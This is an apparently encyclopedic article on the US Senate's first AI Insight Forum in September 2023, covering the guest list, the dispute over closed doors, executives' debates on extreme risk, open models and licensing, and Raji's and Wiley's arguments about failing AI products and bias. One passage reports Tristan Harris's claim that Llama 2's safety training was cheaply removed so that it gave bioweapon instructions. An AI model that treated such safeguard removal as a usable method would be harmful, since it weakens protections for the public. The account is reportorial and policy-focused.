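# Raji, Chowdhury and Wiley at the US Senate's First AI Insight Forum (2023)

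## The closed Senate meeting of 13 September 2023

On 13 September 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, brought 22 guests to Capitol Hill to advise senators on regulating artificial intelligence. More than half were current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. The meeting was the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed sessions that Schumer and three other senators held between September and December. Deborah Raji, Rumman Chowdhury and Maya Wiley were among the minority who came to speak for accountability research and civil rights.

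Much of the argument around the meeting was about whether present harms or extreme risks from AI deserve attention first. Present harms are those that AI systems already in use do to people, such as wrongful denials of benefits, misdiagnoses, hiring discrimination and car crashes. Extreme risks, which many writers call existential risks, are possible future catastrophes from AI, up to the end of civilization or human extinction. Schumer called these "doomsday scenarios."

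An AI system is biased if it gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. The Hill's *Booker, experts highlight civil rights concerns in artificial intelligence* describes a Capitol panel, organized by Senator Cory Booker, where speakers gave the example of mortgage algorithms that turn down people of color more often than white people. Independent audits, done by people who neither built the system nor answer to its maker, are one way to catch such bias.

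### Why Schumer wanted forums

Schumer announced the plan in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he objected partly to the format of congressional hearings, in which witnesses read opening statements and then each member asks questions for five minutes, often on a different issue from the last. By the time Congress had worked through AI this way, Schumer argued, the technology would have turned into something else. Congress also had little earlier legislation to build on, and even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He therefore planned to seat developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers around one table, let them disagree, and get through "years of work in a matter of months."

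The forums supplemented committee hearings. Schumer expected the Senate's committees to keep holding hearings and to write the bills. He counted eight committee hearings on AI so far in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, a speech from the week before the meeting, and the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) put the total at around a dozen by the end of forum week. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* questioned the claim that lawmakers were "starting from scratch", pointing out that legislators had dealt with the subject well before this.

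Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico ran the series with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They began with three briefings for senators over the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. In May 2024 they published their conclusions in a policy document, the Senate roadmap, where they wrote that they had also chosen the format because AI does not fit neatly under any single committee.

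### Who was in the room

All 100 senators were invited to the meeting, which was closed to the public, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*. By Schumer's count, over 60 senators attended. Miller (2023) put the number above 65 in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record of the series for the website Tech Policy Press.

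The guests sat at a large round table. Each had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led the forum. The other senators were there to listen. They could submit questions only in writing, according to CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren criticizes upcoming closed-door AI summit between senators, tech leaders*. That rule may not have been strictly followed. Wiley gave a podcast interview two days later, and the episode notes, Haddad's (2023) *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, mention questions that senators raised and describe senators telling the executives why they distrusted the industry. It is unclear whether this happened at the table or during a break.

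Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), an NPR report, describes two closed sessions with lunch between them. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, said the meeting lasted three hours, but Miller's comparison with the second forum implies six. The three-hour figure may cover only the morning.

Sources disagree on the number of guests. Most reports give 22, Haddad's notes give 24, and the appendix to the Senate roadmap lists 31 names. Nine of the 31 seem to be colleagues who came with a guest from the same organization, such as Nick Clegg with Zuckerberg for Meta, or Brad Smith with Satya Nadella for Microsoft, and leaving them out gives 22.

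| Group | Guests |
|---|---|
| Technology companies, present and former heads included | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Bill Gates (formerly Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (Tesla and X), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
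| Other industries' trade associations | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association), Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association) |
| Labor unions | Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) |
| Civil rights groups | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Researchers and critics of technology | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley, and Mozilla) |

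Miller estimated that around 60% of the guests were public figures from high-profile technology companies. The grouping above gives 12 of 22, or 55%, and counting one more guest as industry would raise that to 59%. Either way, the companies had a majority. In December, a Fortune article (2023) wrongly described all of the first session's guests as powerful tech executives.

Raji was a researcher at Berkeley and a fellow at Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. She studies AI auditing, or how outsiders can find out whether a product works as its maker claims, and for whom. Chowdhury was chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. CDIA, a trade association that compiled a guest list from news accounts, described her as an AI ethics expert and a cofounder of the organization.

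Wiley came from civil rights advocacy. She was president of The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 230 national organizations with a mission to protect the rights of everyone in the United States. Haddad described her in notes as one of only four advocates in the room, but did not name the other three. The count evidently leaves out some of the union leaders or critics in the table.

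### The show of hands

Nearly all early accounts of the day describe Schumer asking everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every hand going up. Schumer told reporters this outside (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*), and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, gave NPR the same account.

The question was very easy to say yes to. Krishna opposed licensing, a rule under which companies may build or release certain AI systems only with a government permit, while Microsoft had endorsed it, so both companies' chiefs could raise a hand without conceding anything. When the four host senators later summarized the meeting in the roadmap, they described an even broader agreement, on government's role in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails," which covers subsidies as well as rules.

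The vote did rule out leaving companies to police themselves. Fifteen AI companies had by then made voluntary, non-binding safety commitments to the White House, eight of them only the day before. Outside the room, Schumer argued that some "rogue" companies would never join such a scheme and would drag the others down to the lowest standard.

The meeting did not settle how to regulate AI. Axios (2023), after interviewing Schumer that day, called it a big question mark. According to Miller, some participants called for a new federal agency, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. In a later version of the Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), Schumer listed the agency among the biggest unanswered questions. The meeting produced no draft law, and Miller found wide agreement that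 Congress was not yet ready to write detailed legislation.

### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, attended but objected to the meeting's format. She said executives who want to shape the rules for their own industry should lobby in public, and senators should be able to question them, sometimes under oath. "We have a forum for doing that," she told the Washington Examiner. "It's called a hearing." Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would stay away from a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Warren and Hawley had both called for breaking up the largest technology companies, so neither was neutral, but the objection about questioning is valid regardless of their views on that issue.

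Others objected more to the guest list than to the meeting being closed. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, wrote that this was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities." Lazzaro (2023) reported her remark the day before the meeting in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said there was skepticism about whether the public's concerns were adequately represented.

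In a post on 31 August, Raji had predicted that many of the chief executives would act as mouthpieces for their communications teams. She wrote that civil society and academia were badly underrepresented, and she suspected that people in government wrongly assumed those groups knew less about the technology. The post appears in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

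The Senate's populists were divided over the critics' objections. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with a dialogue, and Ted Cruz called Warren's objection odd. Young challenged Warren and Hawley to name the experts they thought were missing. Rounds said that no single company would dictate the advice because the guests were competitors who disagreed with one another.

Schumer defended the format by saying that senators needed to hear from people who understood a highly technical field. He compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chip factories. He told reporters that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished," a word he used again in October in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* and that also appears in the roadmap. In Fortune's December article, one defender of the format makes the related argument that no senator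 was delivering a partisan zinger for television.

Closing the meeting probably did little to make the opening statements more candid, roughly as Raji had predicted, because press offices shared several of them. Zuckerberg's company published his text, IBM gave reporters a preview of Krishna's, and Schumer's office released his introduction. Any gain in candor must have come in the discussion afterwards, which outsiders cannot check. Public questioning was also an option, since the leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI had already testified in open session before a Judiciary subcommittee.

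A simpler argument for inviting famous guests is that senators came to see them. Schumer remarked that an event like this does not usually draw 60 senators. The eighth forum, on extreme risks, was held in December with well-known scientists but far fewer celebrities, and Miller listed two senators besides the hosts who attended at least part of it. Some of that drop must be due to the novelty wearing off. Still, senators had to attend to learn from the forums, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said that she had expected a "nothingburger" in September but had learned a lot.

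Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open to the public, according to another report by Axios (2023). All nine stayed private.

### What survives of the meeting

No transcript of the forum is known, though Tech Policy Press has a full transcript of the public Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI held the day before. Anyone who wants to know what the 22 guests told the Senate has to piece it together from three kinds of material, each with its own weakness.

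Official texts are the most reliable sources. They include *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer's comments outside the room, opening statements from Rounds and Heinrich, and a statement that Young made afterwards. Among the guests' texts is *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), which Meta published "as prepared for delivery." At an ordinary speaking pace, its roughly 700 words would take closer to five minutes than the three each guest had. Zuckerberg may have cut the text or spoken quickly, so it is better evidence of his position than of his exact words.

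Wiley discussed the meeting in interviews on CNN and Haddad's podcast, and Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin did so on a Politico podcast. These speakers were in the room, but they were also advocates choosing what to stress. Lazzaro had written beforehand that the meetings were considered classified, but guests could hardly have talked this freely about a classified session.

The rest of what is known about the meeting comes from leaks. Jalonick and O'Brien relied on an attendee who declined to be named because of the forum's rules. That person is the source for several of the executives' positions and for the report that some kind of independent assessment of AI systems had broad support among those present.

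Written statements partly fill the gaps for later forums. Schumer's Senate office published *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page that goes through the October meeting's guests one by one. No such page has been found for the September meeting. The four senators wrote in the roadmap that its appendix links to participants' written statements, and the appendix does list addresses for statements by Max Tegmark, a guest at the second forum, and Anton Korinek, a guest at the third. It appears to list none for anyone at the first, including Raji, Chowdhury and Wiley. The senators' summary of the September meeting in the roadmap is a single paragraph that attributes nothing to any guest by name.

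## What the technology executives argued

The executives' proposals differed considerably, although Sam Altman said after the meeting that "we all share the same incentives of getting this right," as Kang reported in The New York Times. Some wanted public money for research, a few warned that AI could end civilization, and most represented companies that had already promised to test their own systems. They disagreed about whether to give powerful models away and whether anyone should need a permit to build one.

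### Public money for large benefits

The optimistic case reached the public mainly through Schumer. Outside the room, he said that Gates had talked about feeding the hungry, another guest had talked about curing cancer, and a third had asked for "a lot of money, $32 billion," for what he called transformational innovation. He did not name the last two guests or say whether the sum was a single payment or a yearly budget. Kang reported that Sundar Pichai of Google spoke about health and energy.

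The main news reports don't explain how AI would feed people, but the case for this kind of spending is good. Companies build what customers will pay for, and the people who would gain most from a hardier crop or a drug for a neglected disease often cannot pay. Public money can fill that gap. Caution also does harm, because people die while they wait for a cure. Zuckerberg made a milder version of this point in his prepared remarks, where he warned against undervaluing the benefits of the new tools.

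The benefits were only possibilities, and hunger has a lot to do with war and poverty, which better software may not reduce. Some of the money would also go back to companies that sell chips and computing time. Senator Cantwell said the guests agreed on more federal research funding, skilled immigration and education. Fung's CNN report, *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*, described these as traditional priorities of the technology industry.

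### Warnings about the end of civilization

The unnamed attendee told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and Eric Schmidt were the guests who raised existential risks. None of the main reports quotes Schmidt on the subject. In Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023), Schumer mentions Schmidt only as someone who admits to not understanding the algorithms.

Musk's remarks are better documented. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, relied on a person in the room, who said that Musk spoke off the cuff about data centers big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend today. Musk told senators to worry about "deeper AI" and not about self-driving cars, and Raji challenged him on this. Edgerton took "deeper AI" to mean deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, but self-driving software uses deep learning too, so Musk more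 likely meant systems far more intelligent than people.

"If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off," Musk said, according to Kang's source. He also recalled telling Chinese officials that an exceptionally smart AI would end the Communist Party's rule. Speaking to reporters afterwards, he called the chance that AI "will kill us all" low but above zero. He added that because civilization is fragile, even a small chance is worth considering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023).

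Someone who believes this has a straightforward reason to put extreme risks first. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the expected loss among the about eight billion people alive would be eight million lives, before counting anyone who would have been born later. Regulators also usually learn from accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Musk compared the question of an AI regulator to the old controversy over seat belts, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. His argument is stronger than this comparison suggests, because carmakers could add seat belts after people had died in crashes.

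The weak point in this calculation is the probability, which nobody knows how to measure. Multiplying by eight billion makes almost any guess look urgent. The calculation also doesn't show which rules would lower the risk, or by how much.

Many others shared Musk's worry. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include two of the September guests, Altman and Gates, as well as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Musk and Schmidt are not listed among the prominent signatories, although two cofounders of Musk's company xAI are. No leaders from Meta had signed when the statement came out, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press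 Release* (2023).

Many academics with no AI product to sell also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Their signatures are good evidence that the fear was sincere and common among experts, even if critics could suspect companies of talking up extinction to advertise how powerful their products were. The signatures are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Signing did not commit anyone to putting present harms second. In its press release, the Center called it crucial to deal with damage that AI was already doing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued for preparing early, because the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

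The worry led to proposals for new regulators. Attendees told the Post there was some consensus on an international agency for AI, similar to nuclear regulators, an idea Altman had already put to Congress. According to Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises*, Musk wanted a federal department of AI that would work somewhat like the agencies for aviation and financial markets.

### What the companies had already promised

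According to Schumer, some companies said in the meeting that they would try to put guardrails in place themselves. The most developed form of that idea was the voluntary commitments, which eight of the technology companies at the forum had signed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and IBM, Nvidia and Palantir joined on the eve of the forum, in the round the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Hugging Face and Musk's companies had not signed.

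The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets out eight promises. The best known is to do red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its faults. Companies would do this themselves and bring in outside experts, looking for problems ranging from help with biological weapons to bias. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also protect unreleased models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because anyone who has the weights can run the model.

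The other four promises dealt with public trust. Companies would help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what each major new model could and could not do, and prioritize research on discrimination and privacy. They would also support AI for problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

The signatories said they made these promises because thorough red teaming helps products succeed, keeps the public's confidence and guards against threats to national security. They meant the promises to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. The best argument for the promises was speed. Congress had passed no comparable law, and the companies described model testing as an open area of research. A company can replace a bad test within weeks, but one written into a statute may last for years. Signing probably also gave the companies good publicity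 and some influence over future rules, at little legal risk.

The promises had a narrow scope. In the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful than the industry's current best. The September version changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Neither version of these promises covered models already on the market, or most of the software that screens job applicants or scores loans, which does not generate text or images.

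Enforcement was even weaker. The Associated Press noted in July that the companies had agreed to some third-party oversight but had not specified who would audit them or hold them accountable (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, 2023).

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies, the original 15 plus Apple, on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir.

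A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get a zero. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct, though outsiders can judge companies only by what they disclose. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, and that it was unclear whether companies had done anything they would not have done anyway.

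No executive is on record telling the senators that such promises were enough. Zuckerberg said companies had a duty to build products responsibly, but he also called government "ultimately responsible" for balancing the interests at stake.

### The quarrel over open models

Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for others to download, modify and run on their own machines. In his published text, Zuckerberg gave four reasons for this approach. He preferred that American companies set the world's technical standard, and noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. Meta could build in safeguards before release by selecting the training data, red teaming the model and training it further, and cloud providers could add filters. Open software lets more people find flaws and share fixes. Open release also gives smaller businesses access to tools they could not build.

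Zuckerberg left himself some room. He said that Meta did not open everything and would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence.

Gates and Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that open models could create security risks, attendees told Kang. Altman took a middle position, telling reporters that some models are fine to release openly, some future ones may not be, and developers need to evaluate them as they go. The Japan Times (2023), citing people in the room, reported that Zuckerberg, Altman and Gates had offered differing views on the risks.

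Tristan Harris, a guest from outside the industry, told the room that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such information on the internet, according to two people who spoke to the Post. Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, confirmed in the notes for its podcast *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) that he had criticized the model in front of Zuckerberg.

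Harris and Zuckerberg were arguing about different things. If Harris's account is right, the safeguards that Meta trained into the model can be removed cheaply, and a cloud provider's filters don't affect a copy on someone's own computer. That is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's second reason. But Zuckerberg was asking whether the model's answers would help an attacker more than a web search does. Testing that would require comparing people who have the model with people who have only the web, and the Post's account mentions no such comparison.

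His third reason, that many people can find flaws, applies less well to AI models than to ordinary software. Most software users want the repaired version, but someone planning an attack would keep the old model, and Meta has no way to recall it.

Both sides had commercial interests in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to closed models, and free models undercut that business, while Meta made its money from advertising and could afford to give models away.

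### The quarrel over licensing

Krishna opposed licensing and argued instead, in prepared remarks quoted by Fung, that regulation "must account for the context in which AI is deployed." In an undated article that contains the same line, he argued that the law should concentrate on risky uses, because an error in a lending decision can do far more damage than one in a harmless application. He cited computer chips as a precedent, saying that the government never licensed new inventions but does regulate when, where and how people use the products.

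Krishna also thought licensing would protect the companies it was meant to control, since large companies can afford permits more easily than small ones or open-source developers can. IBM had its own stake in this, and the article promotes watsonx, IBM's platform for managing AI in use. But Krishna was probably not just looking after the industry, because he also wanted both the makers and the users of AI to be liable for harm, with no new legal shield like Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

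Accounts of the meeting include less of Microsoft's argument. Cantwell's favorite line from Satya Nadella was that AI needs "copilots" rather than an autopilot. Microsoft also uses the name Copilot for its AI assistants. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a fuller case to reporters nearby. He and Hawley had proposed an independent body that could audit certain systems before granting a license. Blumenthal compared this to how government already oversees the safety of aircraft, cars and drugs.

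Whether it is better to license models or regulate their uses depends largely on the source of the danger. If a model can help someone make a weapon, rules about its use may come too late, since a criminal will ignore them, and inspecting the model before release makes more sense. If the harm comes from a bank or hospital using a system badly, a license for the model could miss it. Licensing therefore fits Musk's fears better, while Krishna's approach is closer to the concerns of the civil rights groups, and a law could include both.

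Licensing also needs an agency to issue permits, and accounts conflict on whether the guests discussed one. Cantwell told CNN there was "no discussion" of a new agency. But Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, listed an independent agency among the ideas that came up. Cantwell may have missed that part of the day.

### Where they stand in late 2026

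Some of these positions have changed since 2023. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk backed the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress did not go as far. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Krishna seems to have moved least.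 He welcomed a federal order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026), but he still points to banking regulators, who regulate what a bank does with AI and do not treat the technology as a special case (Fox Business, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*).

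## What Raji, Chowdhury and Wiley argued

Raji, Chowdhury and Wiley had different concerns. Raji questioned whether AI products work as their makers claim. Wiley wanted enforceable rights for people affected by AI systems. Chowdhury wanted outsiders to test AI models, and saw no need to choose between addressing present harms and extreme risks.

### Raji on products that don't work

Raji told MIT Technology Review after the meeting, which a dozen technology bosses also attended, that most of her remarks there were fact-checking. Fact-checking matters in such a meeting because laws rest on assumptions about what a technology can do. For example, senators will worry about slowing down driving software if they believe it already drives better than people, but will want evidence of safety before anyone sells it if they believe it often fails.

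In her October 2023 Atlantic essay, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, Raji argued that many of AI's harms come from systems that do not work rather than systems that work too well. Musk had warned the senators about machines of almost incomprehensible intelligence, but Raji was worried about software that companies and governments trust even though it isn't good enough.

She had already written a longer academic version with three colleagues, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), whose summary begins, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." In their view, even critics of AI tend to assume that a product performs as advertised and move straight on to whether using it is ethical. They sorted failures into four groups:

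- tasks that no software could do, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal
- mistakes in design or engineering
- problems that appear only once people use the system in the real world
- false or exaggerated claims about what the system can do

In one especially bad case, Michigan used a program called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to decide, without human review, whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. When the state later checked 22,427 of these decisions, it found that 93% were wrong. Better ethical guidelines for detecting fraud would not have helped much, because the program could not reliably identify it.

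If most harms come from AI systems that don't work as claimed, many of the remedies already exist. Buyers can ask for test results, regulators can punish false advertising, and victims can sue. These remedies are much less useful against a model that gives correct instructions for making a weapon, because the harm doesn't come from a malfunction.

Raji's argument also doesn't cover present harms from systems that work well. Accurate facial recognition can help a government track its critics, and a fake video is more damaging when it is convincing. The two kinds of harm also overlap. Many researchers who worry about extreme risks fear a very capable system that pursues goals its makers never intended, which would also be a product failure, though a much larger one. Raji has the advantage of evidence from things that have already happened to people.

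### The exchange over Autopilot

Raji's best-documented remark in the room was about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. After Musk told senators not to worry about self-driving cars, Raji questioned their safety and mentioned Autopilot. Musk did not respond, according to a person in the room who spoke to Kang.

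Bloomberg reported that Musk appeared to play down concerns about self-driving cars and that Raji pushed back. The full story appears on GovTech as *Tech Leaders Talk AI During Closed U.S. Senate Meeting*. It agrees with Kang's account, although both rely on unnamed attendees, who could be the same person. Engadget, crediting Bloomberg, quoted only the second half of Bloomberg's sentence. It wrote that Musk "got into it with" Raji for appearing to downplay the concerns, which, taken literally, means that Raji was the one who played them down.

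At the time, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was two years into an investigation of Autopilot. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use and set aside about half, for example because data was missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The agency described a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen.

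NHTSA's main criticism was that Autopilot would operate in many situations but did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. The regulator concluded that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. On 12 December 2023, three months after the forum, Tesla filed a recall for every model it had equipped with Autopilot. Quartz reported that it covered more than 2 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA soon opened a second investigation into whether the update worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

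These findings support Raji's challenge, but they don't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Showing that would require crash rates per mile on similar roads, and 956 is only a count. Autopilot's record is also poor evidence about the safety of cars that drive with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo's own staff led that study, but if the result is even roughly right, Musk had a reasonable case for self-driving cars in general and a much weaker one for Autopilot.

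In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for his phone when his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla argued that its technology had nothing to do with the crash, and McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him.

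The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (about $129 million). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that they argued excessive awards discourage inventions that benefit society. That is a reason for smaller awards, but it is irrelevant to whether Autopilot contributed to the crash.

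Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a crash seven months before the forum, in which a Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a fire truck on a California highway, killing the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez. The headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) suggests that a loss could have been expensive. According to 凤凰网, the judge had found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and had allowed a fraud claim to go ahead. The case closely matches the last item on Raji's list, a product whose maker exaggerates what it can do.

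Some crashes that people blame on Autopilot don't belong in this history. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pushing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### The medical example

Raji's other important example was medical software that decides which patients get care and underestimates how much Black patients need. The best-known evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. The study covers programs that give people with complicated illnesses extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and does not cover hospital beds.

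The researchers obtained medical records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. A commercial algorithm had given every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider others with fairly high scores. Because the researchers had both the scores and the records, they could check whether patients with the same score were equally sick.

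Among patients with scores at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, about 4.8 each compared with 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick people were if they rarely saw a doctor.

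The algorithm predicted costs quite accurately for both groups, and an insurer planning its budget might have been happy with it. But it failed at the job the hospital gave it, which was to find the patients who most needed help. So the study supports Raji's point about systems that do "not work" only if "working" means doing what the user needs. That seems like the right definition, but it makes failures much harder to spot. A buyer who asked for the algorithm's accuracy would have received a good number, and finding the problem took access to thousands of medical records.

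The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. That is encouraging, since people's habits are rarely so easy to correct. The study did not measure how many patients became sicker or died because they missed the program, so it is good evidence of unfair selection but much weaker evidence of the eventual harm.

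More recent work has shown that hiding race from an algorithm can make its predictions worse. In 2024, Anna Zink, Obermeyer and Emma Pierson studied predictions of colorectal cancer. Family history helps predict the disease, but it was a less reliable guide for Black patients, probably because their records were less complete. An algorithm that took race into account could correct for this and made better predictions. A law banning race as an input would have ruled out that algorithm.

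Language models have a related problem. Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that they had given nine models 1,000 written emergency-room cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often when the patient was described as having a high income. They also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. No real patient received the advice. Companies have since replaced most of those models, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones.

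### Wiley on enforceable rights

Wiley was more concerned with who makes the rules. Before the forum, she told Bloomberg Government that the technology industry could not set guardrails without "the voices, viewpoints, and experiences" of the people affected by AI. Her argument is partly about fairness and partly practical, since someone whom a screening program has turned down for five apartments knows something about the program that its developers may not.

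Afterwards she said the unanimous support for regulation encouraged her, but turning it into policy would take more discussion. She told reporters the difficulty was keeping up with the technology while building in safety, transparency and accountability "in the front end so people aren't harmed later," according to GovTech. She continued the argument on CNN and on Haddad's podcast.

Some senators had reached the same conclusion from their experience with social media. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, did not want to "let the techies figure it out, and we'll fix it later," as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Musk Says Closed-Door Meeting Between Tech Leaders and Senators Yielded "Civilized Discussion"*.

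Wiley's organization, the Leadership Conference, wanted protections that companies and agencies could not ignore. In 2022 the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, and data privacy. It also said people should be told when an automated system is making a decision about them and be able to reach a human instead. The blueprint was not binding, and in August 2023 the Leadership Conference and other groups asked President Biden to make it binding policy for the federal government.

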